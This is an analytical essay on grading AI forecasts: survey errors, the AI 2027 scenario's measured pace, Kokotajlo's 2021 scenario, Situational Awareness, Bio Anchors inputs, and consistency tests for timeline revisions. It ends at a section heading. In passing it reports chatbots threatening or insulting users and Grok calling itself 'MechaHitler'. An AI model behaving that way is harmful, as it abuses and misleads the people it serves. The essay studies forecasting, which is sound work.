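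Respondents to the same survey also predicted when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate. The median expert gave 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2028. Together, the experts' two answers imply that the time horizon, which doubled during the survey, would take three or four years to grow from 3.4 hours to 8. Either the experts had a reason to expect a sharp slowdown, or many of them didn't compare their two answers.

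The Millennium Prize forecast will get a decent score, although the experts probably thought the event very unlikely to come so soon. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected their answers in August and September 2025, and OpenAI published its proof just under a year after the survey closed. A forecast of 60% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.16. But an expert who gave a 60% chance by 2040, and thought the event equally likely in each year until it happened, would have given it only about 6% a year. A question with a single distant deadline doesn't measure how soon forecasters expect the event. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

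### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's most quoted early result was partly a mistake. It came from a question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks and outperform any human software engineer. The first version of the LEAP paper reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of most closely matching reality, and the slow scenario a 28% chance.

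However, the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not for the chances of each scenario. An expert who is certain that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" and everyone else will choose "moderate" should answer 20% for "rapid", despite thinking that it has no chance of winning the vote. Someone who is 51% sure of that split should give the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. The expected vote share equals the probability only if the panel will be unanimous, and LEAP's panelists disagree on nearly every question.

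Readers raised this on an online forum soon after the paper came out in November 2025. They also complained that some summaries gave the figures as the chances of the scenarios, when a scenario could be the closest of the three and still describe the world poorly. The institute accepted the criticism and within weeks corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This was a good response, but the revised figure is much less useful, because readers can't work out from it how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

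In a later question about AGI, LEAP avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert says 80%. The panel's widely quoted date of 2050 comes from a second question, which assumes that this happens and so leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The experts gave 2050 as the year the conditional chance reaches 50% and 2065 as the year it reaches 75%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel's forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is.

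A smaller dispute followed in February 2026, over a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that the institute's blog summary dropped qualifications from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the subject. Still, readers would be wise to look up the exact question before quoting a LEAP result.

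### Who underestimated AI most?

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who allowed six to 18 months for what company leaders predicted within six would have done pretty well.

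There is strong evidence that forecasts have tended to be too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd also includes his own failures. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% a year before that.

It is less clear that these results show who forecasts AI best. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the older one. The faster trend did continue, which made nearly every forecast of benchmarks, time horizons and revenue too low. The comparison therefore has many questions but perhaps only two or three independent ones, and anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored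 better.

The questions also favor Todd's conclusion, because they cover benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where AI has moved fastest. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters overestimated both the SWE-bench Verified score and public concern about AI. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" fairly describes AI's capabilities and its makers' revenue, but not its effect on the wider economy.

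One of his examples may even support the opposite conclusion. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had shown them a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. A later version put the value for November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If 5.7% comes from the same series, the share grew by about 40% from that midpoint, while the panelists expected it to double, so their forecast was too low mainly because their starting value was too low.

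Ranking superforecasters below experts fits the results of the 2022 tournament better than those of LEAP. The LEAP paper found that the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress, and that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed little. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected longer time horizons and an earlier date for AGI than the experts did. They may have learned from their earlier mistakes, which a ranking based on old forecasts wouldn't show.

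Company leaders are the hardest group to compare because they didn't answer the same questions. They choose what to predict and rarely give a probability. The rule of allowing six to 18 months is generous, since a prediction can be off by up to a factor of three and still count as correct. Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, so it would need to be tested on predictions that are still open. For a prediction that AGI is two years away, it would give a window of two to six years, which is probably too wide to plan around.

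Todd considers the *AI 2027* scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, and cites an estimate from its authors' blog that progress has been 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

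Todd's most useful argument is that people should treat a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a doubling, comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%. Instead, they see a gain of two points and expect about two more. Steinhardt's forecasters made this mistake when they expected MATH scores to rise by six points from 7%, and LEAP's experts made a similar one with difficult programming problems. Todd's reasoning has to stop working near the top of the scale, where forecasters' predictions for SWE-bench Verified were too high.

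### Does short-term accuracy show whom to believe about AGI?

The organizers of the 2022 tournament hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on AGI to trust, since nobody can wait until 2050 to find out. They divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about the rest of the century as the least accurate, and the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero.

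This doesn't rule out a connection. Only 38 questions had resolved, and most were about topics like hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A person's score on so few questions is partly luck, which would hide a modest correlation. But this tournament doesn't support the claim that good forecasters have shown AI risk to be small, or large.

The AI Digest survey is a more direct test, because many of its questions were about AI research. Epoch compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, those who expected it later scored slightly higher on average (0.059 against −0.014, where higher is better). The difference is tiny given that individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and it could often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

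The comparison tells us little about real skeptics, though, because 90% of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Even most of the "later" group had short timelines by the standards of LEAP, and more so by those of the researchers who expected full automation of labor in 2116.

People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Erdil can expect high benchmark scores and still think they reveal little about whether AI can replace a worker, so more benchmark forecasts won't settle such a disagreement. Sarma and colleagues likewise describe people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and look at the same data, yet reach very different conclusions about timelines.

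One good result doesn't guarantee another, even over short periods. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 respondents in the 2025 survey. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that her mid-January 2026 forecast for the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 50% success already looked clearly too conservative by early March. That is only one forecast, and few people have a better record on AI.

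Questions on which the two sides disagree, such as how much AI speeds up AI research or how many jobs it takes over, would be more informative. One such question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

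## How scenarios and timeline models are graded

A formula can score a tournament forecast, but a scenario usually gives no probabilities, and one with dozens of events is almost certain to get at least one wrong. If a scenario contained 50 independent events, each with a 90% chance of happening on time, there would be about a 0.5% chance that all of them did. Readers would therefore learn almost nothing about how well its author understood the subject from seeing it marked "false".

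In an interview, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, accepts that anyone telling a whole story is "definitely going to get a whole ton of things wrong" (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). People who grade scenarios therefore check the parts separately or measure how fast real events are progressing compared with the scenario's timeline.

### Turning dates into a speed

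Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over its programming and then, during 2027, improve themselves until they far exceed human abilities. To grade it, the authors take the level a measure has reached in reality and find when it reached that level in the scenario. They then divide the time this took in the scenario by the time it took in reality. The result is the pace of progress, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as in the scenario.

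In the scenario, a leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published and reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The pace of its growth relative to the scenario depends on the start date used for the comparison.

| Counting from | Time in the scenario | Time in reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 5 months | 9 months | 0.56 |
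| April 2025 | 2 months | 6 months | 0.33 |
| May 2025 | 1 month | 5 months | 0.20 |

April is the fair choice because the authors made the forecast then. Even so, the pace could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.49, since "June" and "October" can each mean any day of the month and the period is so short. Commenting on a review of the scenario at the blog Second Thoughts (2026), Lifland gives the authors' own figure as 44%. He adds that valuations had since caught up with the scenario, which has a company worth $1 trillion in April 2026. A private company's valuation tends to jump when it sells shares, so this measure can go from half speed to full speed in a few months.

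A delay can also seem small in absolute terms but large relative to the forecast period. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from October 2025, found that the scenario's predictions for August had come true by the end of September, "late by weeks, not months". One commenter replied that August was only about four months after the scenario's publication, so a month's delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than predicted.

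The post's grading was also lenient about which scores counted. For SWE-bench Verified, it used a score of 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got by making several attempts at each problem and choosing among them. For OSWorld, the scenario forecast 65% on the original benchmark, but the post compared this with a score of 62% on the revised version. One older model had scored 8 points higher on the revised version than on the original, and another 7 points lower, so it was unclear whether the switch raised or lowered the result.

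### 65%, 75% or 84%

In their February 2026 grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo got the overall pace of 65% by averaging the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combining the categories. When they combined the 15 predictions individually instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

The figures differ mainly because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, the amount of computing power companies use, and most of these were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want compute to count for nearly half the result, since they are fairly confident about how much of it companies will have and much less sure what AI will be able to do with it. This is a good reason, and it led them to the least flattering of the three figures, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the weights before seeing the results.

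The largest clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score the authors counted was 74.5%. If the predicted rise was a straight line, the scenario reached 74.5% about a fifth of the way along, so actual progress was roughly 0.2 times the predicted pace.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The grading combines revenue and valuations into one category, with an average pace of 80% of the scenario's. Since valuations were at 44%, revenue must have been at about 116%. The average makes both look moderately slow, although revenue grew slightly faster than predicted and valuations grew much more slowly.

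The lowest figure was 17%, for how much AI speeds up AI research. The review at Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because everything dramatic in the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was misleading because, since publication, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, which meant the scenario's starting point was too high.

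An invented example shows how a wrong starting estimate can distort the measured pace. Suppose a scenario starts with AI speeding up research by 25% and adds 2.5 percentage points a month. If the true speedup started at 5% and rose at the same rate, it would reach 30% after ten months. The scenario reaches 30% after two months, so progress would be graded at 0.2 times the predicted pace, even though the speedup grew at the forecast rate.

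This is a convincing defense of the forecast growth rate, but the forecast was still wrong about how useful AI was when it was published. The figure is also partly a guess, because nobody can observe the speed-up directly. In a controlled trial by METR, early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slower, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported in a company survey that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if the staff were right, research as a whole would speed up much less than coding, because researchers still have to wait for computing power.

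### Two curves for one forecast

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI progress on METR's time horizons, the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, with two curves. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as one curve and 0.66 times as fast as the other.

The second curve was published in April 2025 and contained an error that outside criticism later exposed. The first is a typical curve from the authors' model at the time, chosen from those in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. The authors report both scores, 1.04 for the model and 0.66 for the published graph. The first is the better guide to whether their reasoning was sound, but a track record should use the second, since forecasters can't expect credit for a curve they didn't publish.

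Being on pace so far may also mean little, because the curve gets much steeper, rising to about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. METR's record time horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 120 hours by December would require more than five doublings, or about one every six weeks.

### Was the scenario supposed to be on time?

Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the pace to forecast. In the scenario, the move from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027, and takes the whole year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and end in mid-2029. They expect growth in computing power and hiring to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

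The AI 2027 team expected a pace below 1. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggests reading it as "80th percentile fast", meaning roughly a four in five chance that reality would be slower. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, though it was no longer his median forecast.

The way people write scenarios may also make them too fast. Several commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* point out that a story that gives each step its most likely duration will probably finish too early. A step can go only a little faster than expected, since it can't take less than no time, but it can go much slower. Suppose a story has six steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. The most likely version, in which every step takes three months, lasts 18 months but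 has only about a 5% chance of happening. The average is about 32 months. Even if all those probabilities were right, events would on average move at little more than half the story's pace.

Lifland answered that the authors had only partly worked this way, because they also tried to keep the whole trajectory plausible. Still, a pace of 65% is weak evidence that their probabilities were wrong, though it is a much better reason not to use the scenario's dates as a plan.

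### The August regrading

In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to the 70–90% that Todd cites. The range depends on which measures they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo uses 75%, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. The Automated Coder is the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs.

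AI progress explains only part of the increase, because the authors also changed which predictions they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025. They also left out the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company, for lack of data. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, since a deadline missed in 2025 is weak evidence about the pace in 2026. But the result is a poor measure of how well the scenario has done, because any scenario would score better with its early misses removed.

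In the new grading, the scenario's largest error was on public salience, or how much the public cares about AI. The survey Lifland and colleagues had chosen as their measure showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a different one. A commenter on the forum copy of their update objected that AI forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One of the update's authors agreed that readers should trust the survey over the team's impressions, and wondered whether to leave salience out of the pace calculation altogether, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. Leaving it out would be reasonable for a forecast of capabilities, but it would also remove the scenario's worst result.

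The written predictions for mid-2026 did worse than those for earlier periods. In a chapter titled "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes getting computing power. The authors concede that this doesn't seem to have happened, and that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't reached the security level the scenario gives OpenBrain by then. They call the claim that Chinese models are six months behind "basically right", although their blog puts the measured gap at about seven months and the forum copy at about four.

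### When outsiders do the grading

An independent online tracker covers 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, a total of 27, or 51%. It listed another 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable.

That 51% is lower than one would expect from the authors' own assessment that most of their written predictions were on pace. The gap is mainly due to 22 predictions without a clear result. Without them, the tracker's success rate would be 27 out of 31, or 87%. The tracker's maintainer found that progress on benchmarks and computing power tended to be slower than predicted, while some security developments came earlier than predicted. In the scenario, AI finds software vulnerabilities on a large scale in early 2027, but Anthropic's Mythos did so about a year sooner.

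Authors who grade their own predictions know what they meant, which helps them judge vague sentences but also makes it easier to excuse mistakes. In the scenario, coding AIs take instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo saw little sign of this in 2025, but judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct because AI agents were working more independently. The scenario also describes no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users. Lifland and Kokotajlo list a July 2025 incident, in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", as a possible counterexample, but leave it undecided because a footnote had excluded behavior that users provoke.

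On other points they graded themselves strictly. They had given OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but reported that the real gap between the top US companies was zero to two months. They also admitted that some of the scenario's statements were easy to get right because they were already true when it came out. A tracker that counts such statements as confirmed predictions overstates the scenario's accuracy.

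### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had come true and wrote one for 2023, and continued this way to 2026.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picks out 35 predictions for the first three years and grades them.

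| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's own total row has 8 and 6 in the last two columns, which doesn't match the yearly figures.)

More than half of the predictions in Kokotajlo's story were completely correct, which is impressive for a story written to explore one possible future. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected if errors build up. The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty, from 1 (generally known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it), and multiplied this by a correctness score from 0 to 2, which keeps an author from doing well by predicting the obvious. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37, while an earlier study by the research group Arb had given the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov 2.50. The grader admits that the comparison is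 unfair to Asimov, whose predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

The exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo. At least one verdict is doubtful. The grader counts the prediction that companies would train nothing "substantially bigger" in 2024 among the most impressive successes, but Kokotajlo agreed when Collier told him that companies did train some bigger models that year.

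Kokotajlo predicted some important events too late. He expected the US-China fight over chip exports in 2024 and expert-level AI play of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both arrived in late 2022. By the pace method, the first came more than twice as fast as he predicted and the second about three times as fast. His prediction that new chip factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024 was too early. Only three of the seven that opened between 2022 and 2024 seem able to make chips useful for AI, and none can make the most advanced ones.

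The scenario's worst miss was its prediction that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would divide the internet by 2026 into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he also thought the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That possibility could count in his favor only if he specified how someone could detect the effect.

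He was right that useful AI assistants would arrive in about 2026, but wrong about how companies would build them. In his story, companies train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and the skills carry over to office work. Companies instead trained models on programming, mathematics and web research. A grader who checks only events would mark his prediction correct, but one who also checks causes would mark half of it wrong. The causes matter more to a reader deciding whether to trust his next scenario.

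In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged anyone who held the errors against him to produce an equally detailed story from the same year that was more accurate. This is a fair test of skill, because a scenario's accuracy, like a Brier score, needs a baseline for comparison. But there are few rival scenarios to compare. One of the people debating *AI 2027* wished that somebody had written a slower scenario through 2028, to provide a second set of benchmark forecasts to check.

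### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay of June 2024 makes an argument instead of telling a story. It predicts AGI by 2027, computing clusters that cost a trillion dollars, and an arms race between the US and China. Aschenbrenner forecasts AGI by adding up improvements from several sources, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In June 2025 Nathan Delisle checked the numbers for each source, much as a grader can check a model's inputs.

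In *How did Leo do?*, Harris (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude to compare the main claims with the evidence as of March 2026 and to criticize its own findings twice. Readers were impressed by how well such specific predictions had held up, apart from those about China. One corrected a revenue figure, and another linked to Delisle's audit, which Harris hadn't seen and thought looked more careful.

A few months later, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two unresolved and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. According to the scorecard, this damages the original essay's case about China, since the US can't easily keep a lead if anyone can download models nearly as good.

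Only one of the four predictions has been resolved, and it was wrong. The other three are on track but have not come true yet, so the scorecard does not show a 75% success rate. It will be far more informative at the end of 2027, because a forecast of AGI by 2027 can stay on track until its last few months.

### Grading a model by its inputs

A timeline model can be easier to grade than a scenario because its date comes from explicit numbers. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra finished a report for Open Philanthropy known as Bio Anchors. It uses biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. It then estimates when companies could afford that much "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Its median estimate was the early 2050s.

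Nobody can mark that date wrong until AGI arrives, though few forecasters now expect it to take that long. The blog Cold Takes warned readers not to treat the model as "pinpointing" a year. But some of the model's inputs cover every year since 2020, so people can already check them.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's forecasts with measurements from Epoch AI. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, but she left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year and which improved by about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, or about 140,000-fold over five years instead of 600-fold.

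Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match an image classifier from 2012. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She suspected that progress toward transformative AI would be slower than progress on one narrow test, so she assumed a longer halving time, which cut the yearly rate of improvement by more than half. Even the paper's rate would have been too low. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 that image test was easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

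On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". As evidence, he says that John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got AGI in 2030. But in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, Epoch's growth rates alone move the date only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also had to assume that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, which lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². The 2030 date therefore depends on correcting two estimates, how fast effective compute would grow and how much of it AGI would need. The second correction is much less certain, because Crox had little data on how much research AI could automate.

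This supports Cotra's critics, who mainly doubted that anyone could estimate how much computation AGI needs. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method failed, not just one number. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is nearly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product will typically be off by a factor of four or five. But one guess with no connection to reality can ruin the calculation, and averaging it with others only hides the problem. One of Cotra's anchors was the computation done by all animals throughout evolution, most of it by tiny worms.

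Alexander replies in advance that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one would hardly change the date. This is true, but it doesn't show that that anchor was right. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports another problem, which the reader David Schneider-Joseph noticed. Cotra estimated that the AI of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they gave almost no information about the AI of 2020.

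The model's range of likely dates was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out that it should have used ranges instead of single values for important inputs, including algorithmic progress. A wide enough range for algorithmic progress would have made the 2030s much more probable in the model.

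Grading the inputs assumes that they produced the date. Another commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggests that the date may also have partly shaped the inputs, because social pressure favored one that sounded reasonable. If Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, other numbers might have shifted to compensate, without any intent to deceive. No one can test this now. Modelers can guard against it by fixing their inputs before they see the result. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues write that they tried to do this, except that Lifland saw the output of a simplified version before choosing some of the numbers.

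## How forecasters revise their timelines

Kokotajlo and Lifland have each changed their dates for AGI about ten times since 2018. Forecasters should revise when they learn something relevant, so these changes aren't a fault in themselves. But some patterns of revision show that a forecaster is making a mistake, and people can spot them long before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

### What a consistent revision looks like

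Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, and a company is about to release a new model. The forecaster thinks the model is equally likely to impress or disappoint, and would move to 60% if it impressed. A disappointing model must lower the forecast to 20%, because the average of 60% and 20% is 40%. If disappointment would leave the forecast at 40%, the average would be 50%, and the forecaster should already be giving a 50% chance.

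A forecaster's probability today should generally equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Forecasters can therefore expect to change their minds, but they can't consistently expect to change them in a particular direction. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Divisible Updating*, a paper on alternatives to Bayes' rule, notes that beliefs form a martingale when people follow that rule, which is the standard formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence.

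A run of revisions in one direction could still be chance. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, provide a test that works before the outcome is known. It compares two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. *Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. For a consistent forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty, on average. If *p* is today's probability and *P* is tomorrow's, whose average is *p*, then

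average of (*P* − *p*)² = average of *P*² − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*) − average of *P*(1 − *P*)

In the example, the forecast moves 20 points either way, so movement is 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at either 0.24 or 0.16, so it falls by 0.04 on average.

A forecaster who swings between 40% and 60% after every headline fails this test. Ten swings add up to 0.40 of movement, though even learning the answer for certain would remove only 0.24 of uncertainty. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 90% in forty one-point steps fails in the other direction, with 0.004 of movement and a 0.16 fall in uncertainty, and could have predicted most of the steps. The two quantities are equal only on average, so a fair test needs many forecasts.

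People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. An AI forecaster with the same habits would revise their timeline too much after each new model and too little after a rare, decisive result.

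According to a reply to a reader on AI Futures Project's blog, uncertainty should shrink on average "or else we're messing something up", but it can still grow when timelines lengthen, because the remaining probability spreads over more years.

### How a date can recede without a mistake

Most AI forecasters publish median dates instead of probabilities for a fixed year, and a median can move in a predictable direction even if the forecaster is perfectly consistent.

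If a milestone arrives at a constant rate of 6.9% a year, however long people have already waited, the chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is e^(−0.069*t*). This falls to one half after about ten years, so the median arrival date is always about ten years away and moves one year later for each year the milestone doesn't arrive. In 2020 the median is 2030. If the milestone still hasn't arrived by 2021, the median is 2031, and by 2025 it is 2035.

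This is consistent with the rule about averages, which applies to the probability of a fixed event. In 2020, the chance of the milestone by 2030 is 50%. The milestone has a 93.3% chance of not arriving in the first year, which would lower the forecast to 46.4%, and a 6.7% chance of arriving, which would raise it to 100%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50%.

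How fast a forecaster's median moves later as time passes depends on the shape of their distribution. If they are sure the milestone will arrive within ten years and think every moment in that period equally likely, an uneventful year moves the median by only six months. If they take a long wait as a sign that the problem is harder than it looked, the median can move by more than a year per year. So a later median doesn't by itself show that the forecaster was wrong. When the median doesn't change, the forecaster has seen progress, as with Kokotajlo's, which stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025 while the time remaining fell from about four and a half years to two and a half.

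### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI

In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland reconstructs both men's median forecasts up to January 2026, with quotations and reasons where he could find them.

| Date | Forecaster | Median for AGI | Recorded reason | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Kokotajlo | 2070 to 2050 | None | Unknown |
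| November 2020 | Kokotajlo | 2050 to 2030 | None, but he was now dating a "point of no return" | Partly a changed definition |
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2060 to 2050 | Unexpectedly high scores on MATH and MMLU | New evidence |
| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2029 to 2027 | None, but he had just joined OpenAI | Unknown |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2050 to 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's shorter timelines | Probably new evidence |
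| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2038 to 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner | Other people's views |
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from a timeline model; RE-Bench scores | Changed model and new evidence |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | An argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing | Changed model |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | Final results from the timeline model | Changed model |
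| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model; signs that AI tools slowed programmers | Corrected mistake and new evidence |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt | Other people's views |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model | Changed model |
| By January 2026 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 to December 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* | At least partly new evidence |

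New evidence alone explains few of these moves. The two largest, both Kokotajlo's, have no recorded reason. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why his median moved by twelve years between 2022 and 2024. Such a record would be far more useful if forecasters wrote a sentence of explanation with each new date.

The early dates are also rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 and 2050 are guesses at the medians implied by the 30% and 40% chances he gave for 2040. The series combines forecasts of AGI, the automation of nearly all remote jobs and transformative AI, which are different milestones. By the end of the series, both men were forecasting what they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

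In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains why Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing the scenario in 2024. Kokotajlo thought that AIs were already very good at most things other than long tasks, and that companies had barely begun to train them on those. He also couldn't think of a benchmark whose trend would reach the top later than 2027.

Lifland's forecasts show how the rule about averages can be useful even without a full record. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at a little over 10%. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, so he gave it at least a 50% chance by 2036. A consistent forecaster who starts at 10% should reach 50% at most one time in five, because otherwise the average of the later forecasts would be above 10%. A single revision doesn't prove that the original forecast was too low, and the milestone changed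 slightly, from transformative AI to AGI. But if most forecasters who started at 10% also rose to 50%, their original forecasts were too low as a group.

### titotal's criticism of the timeline model

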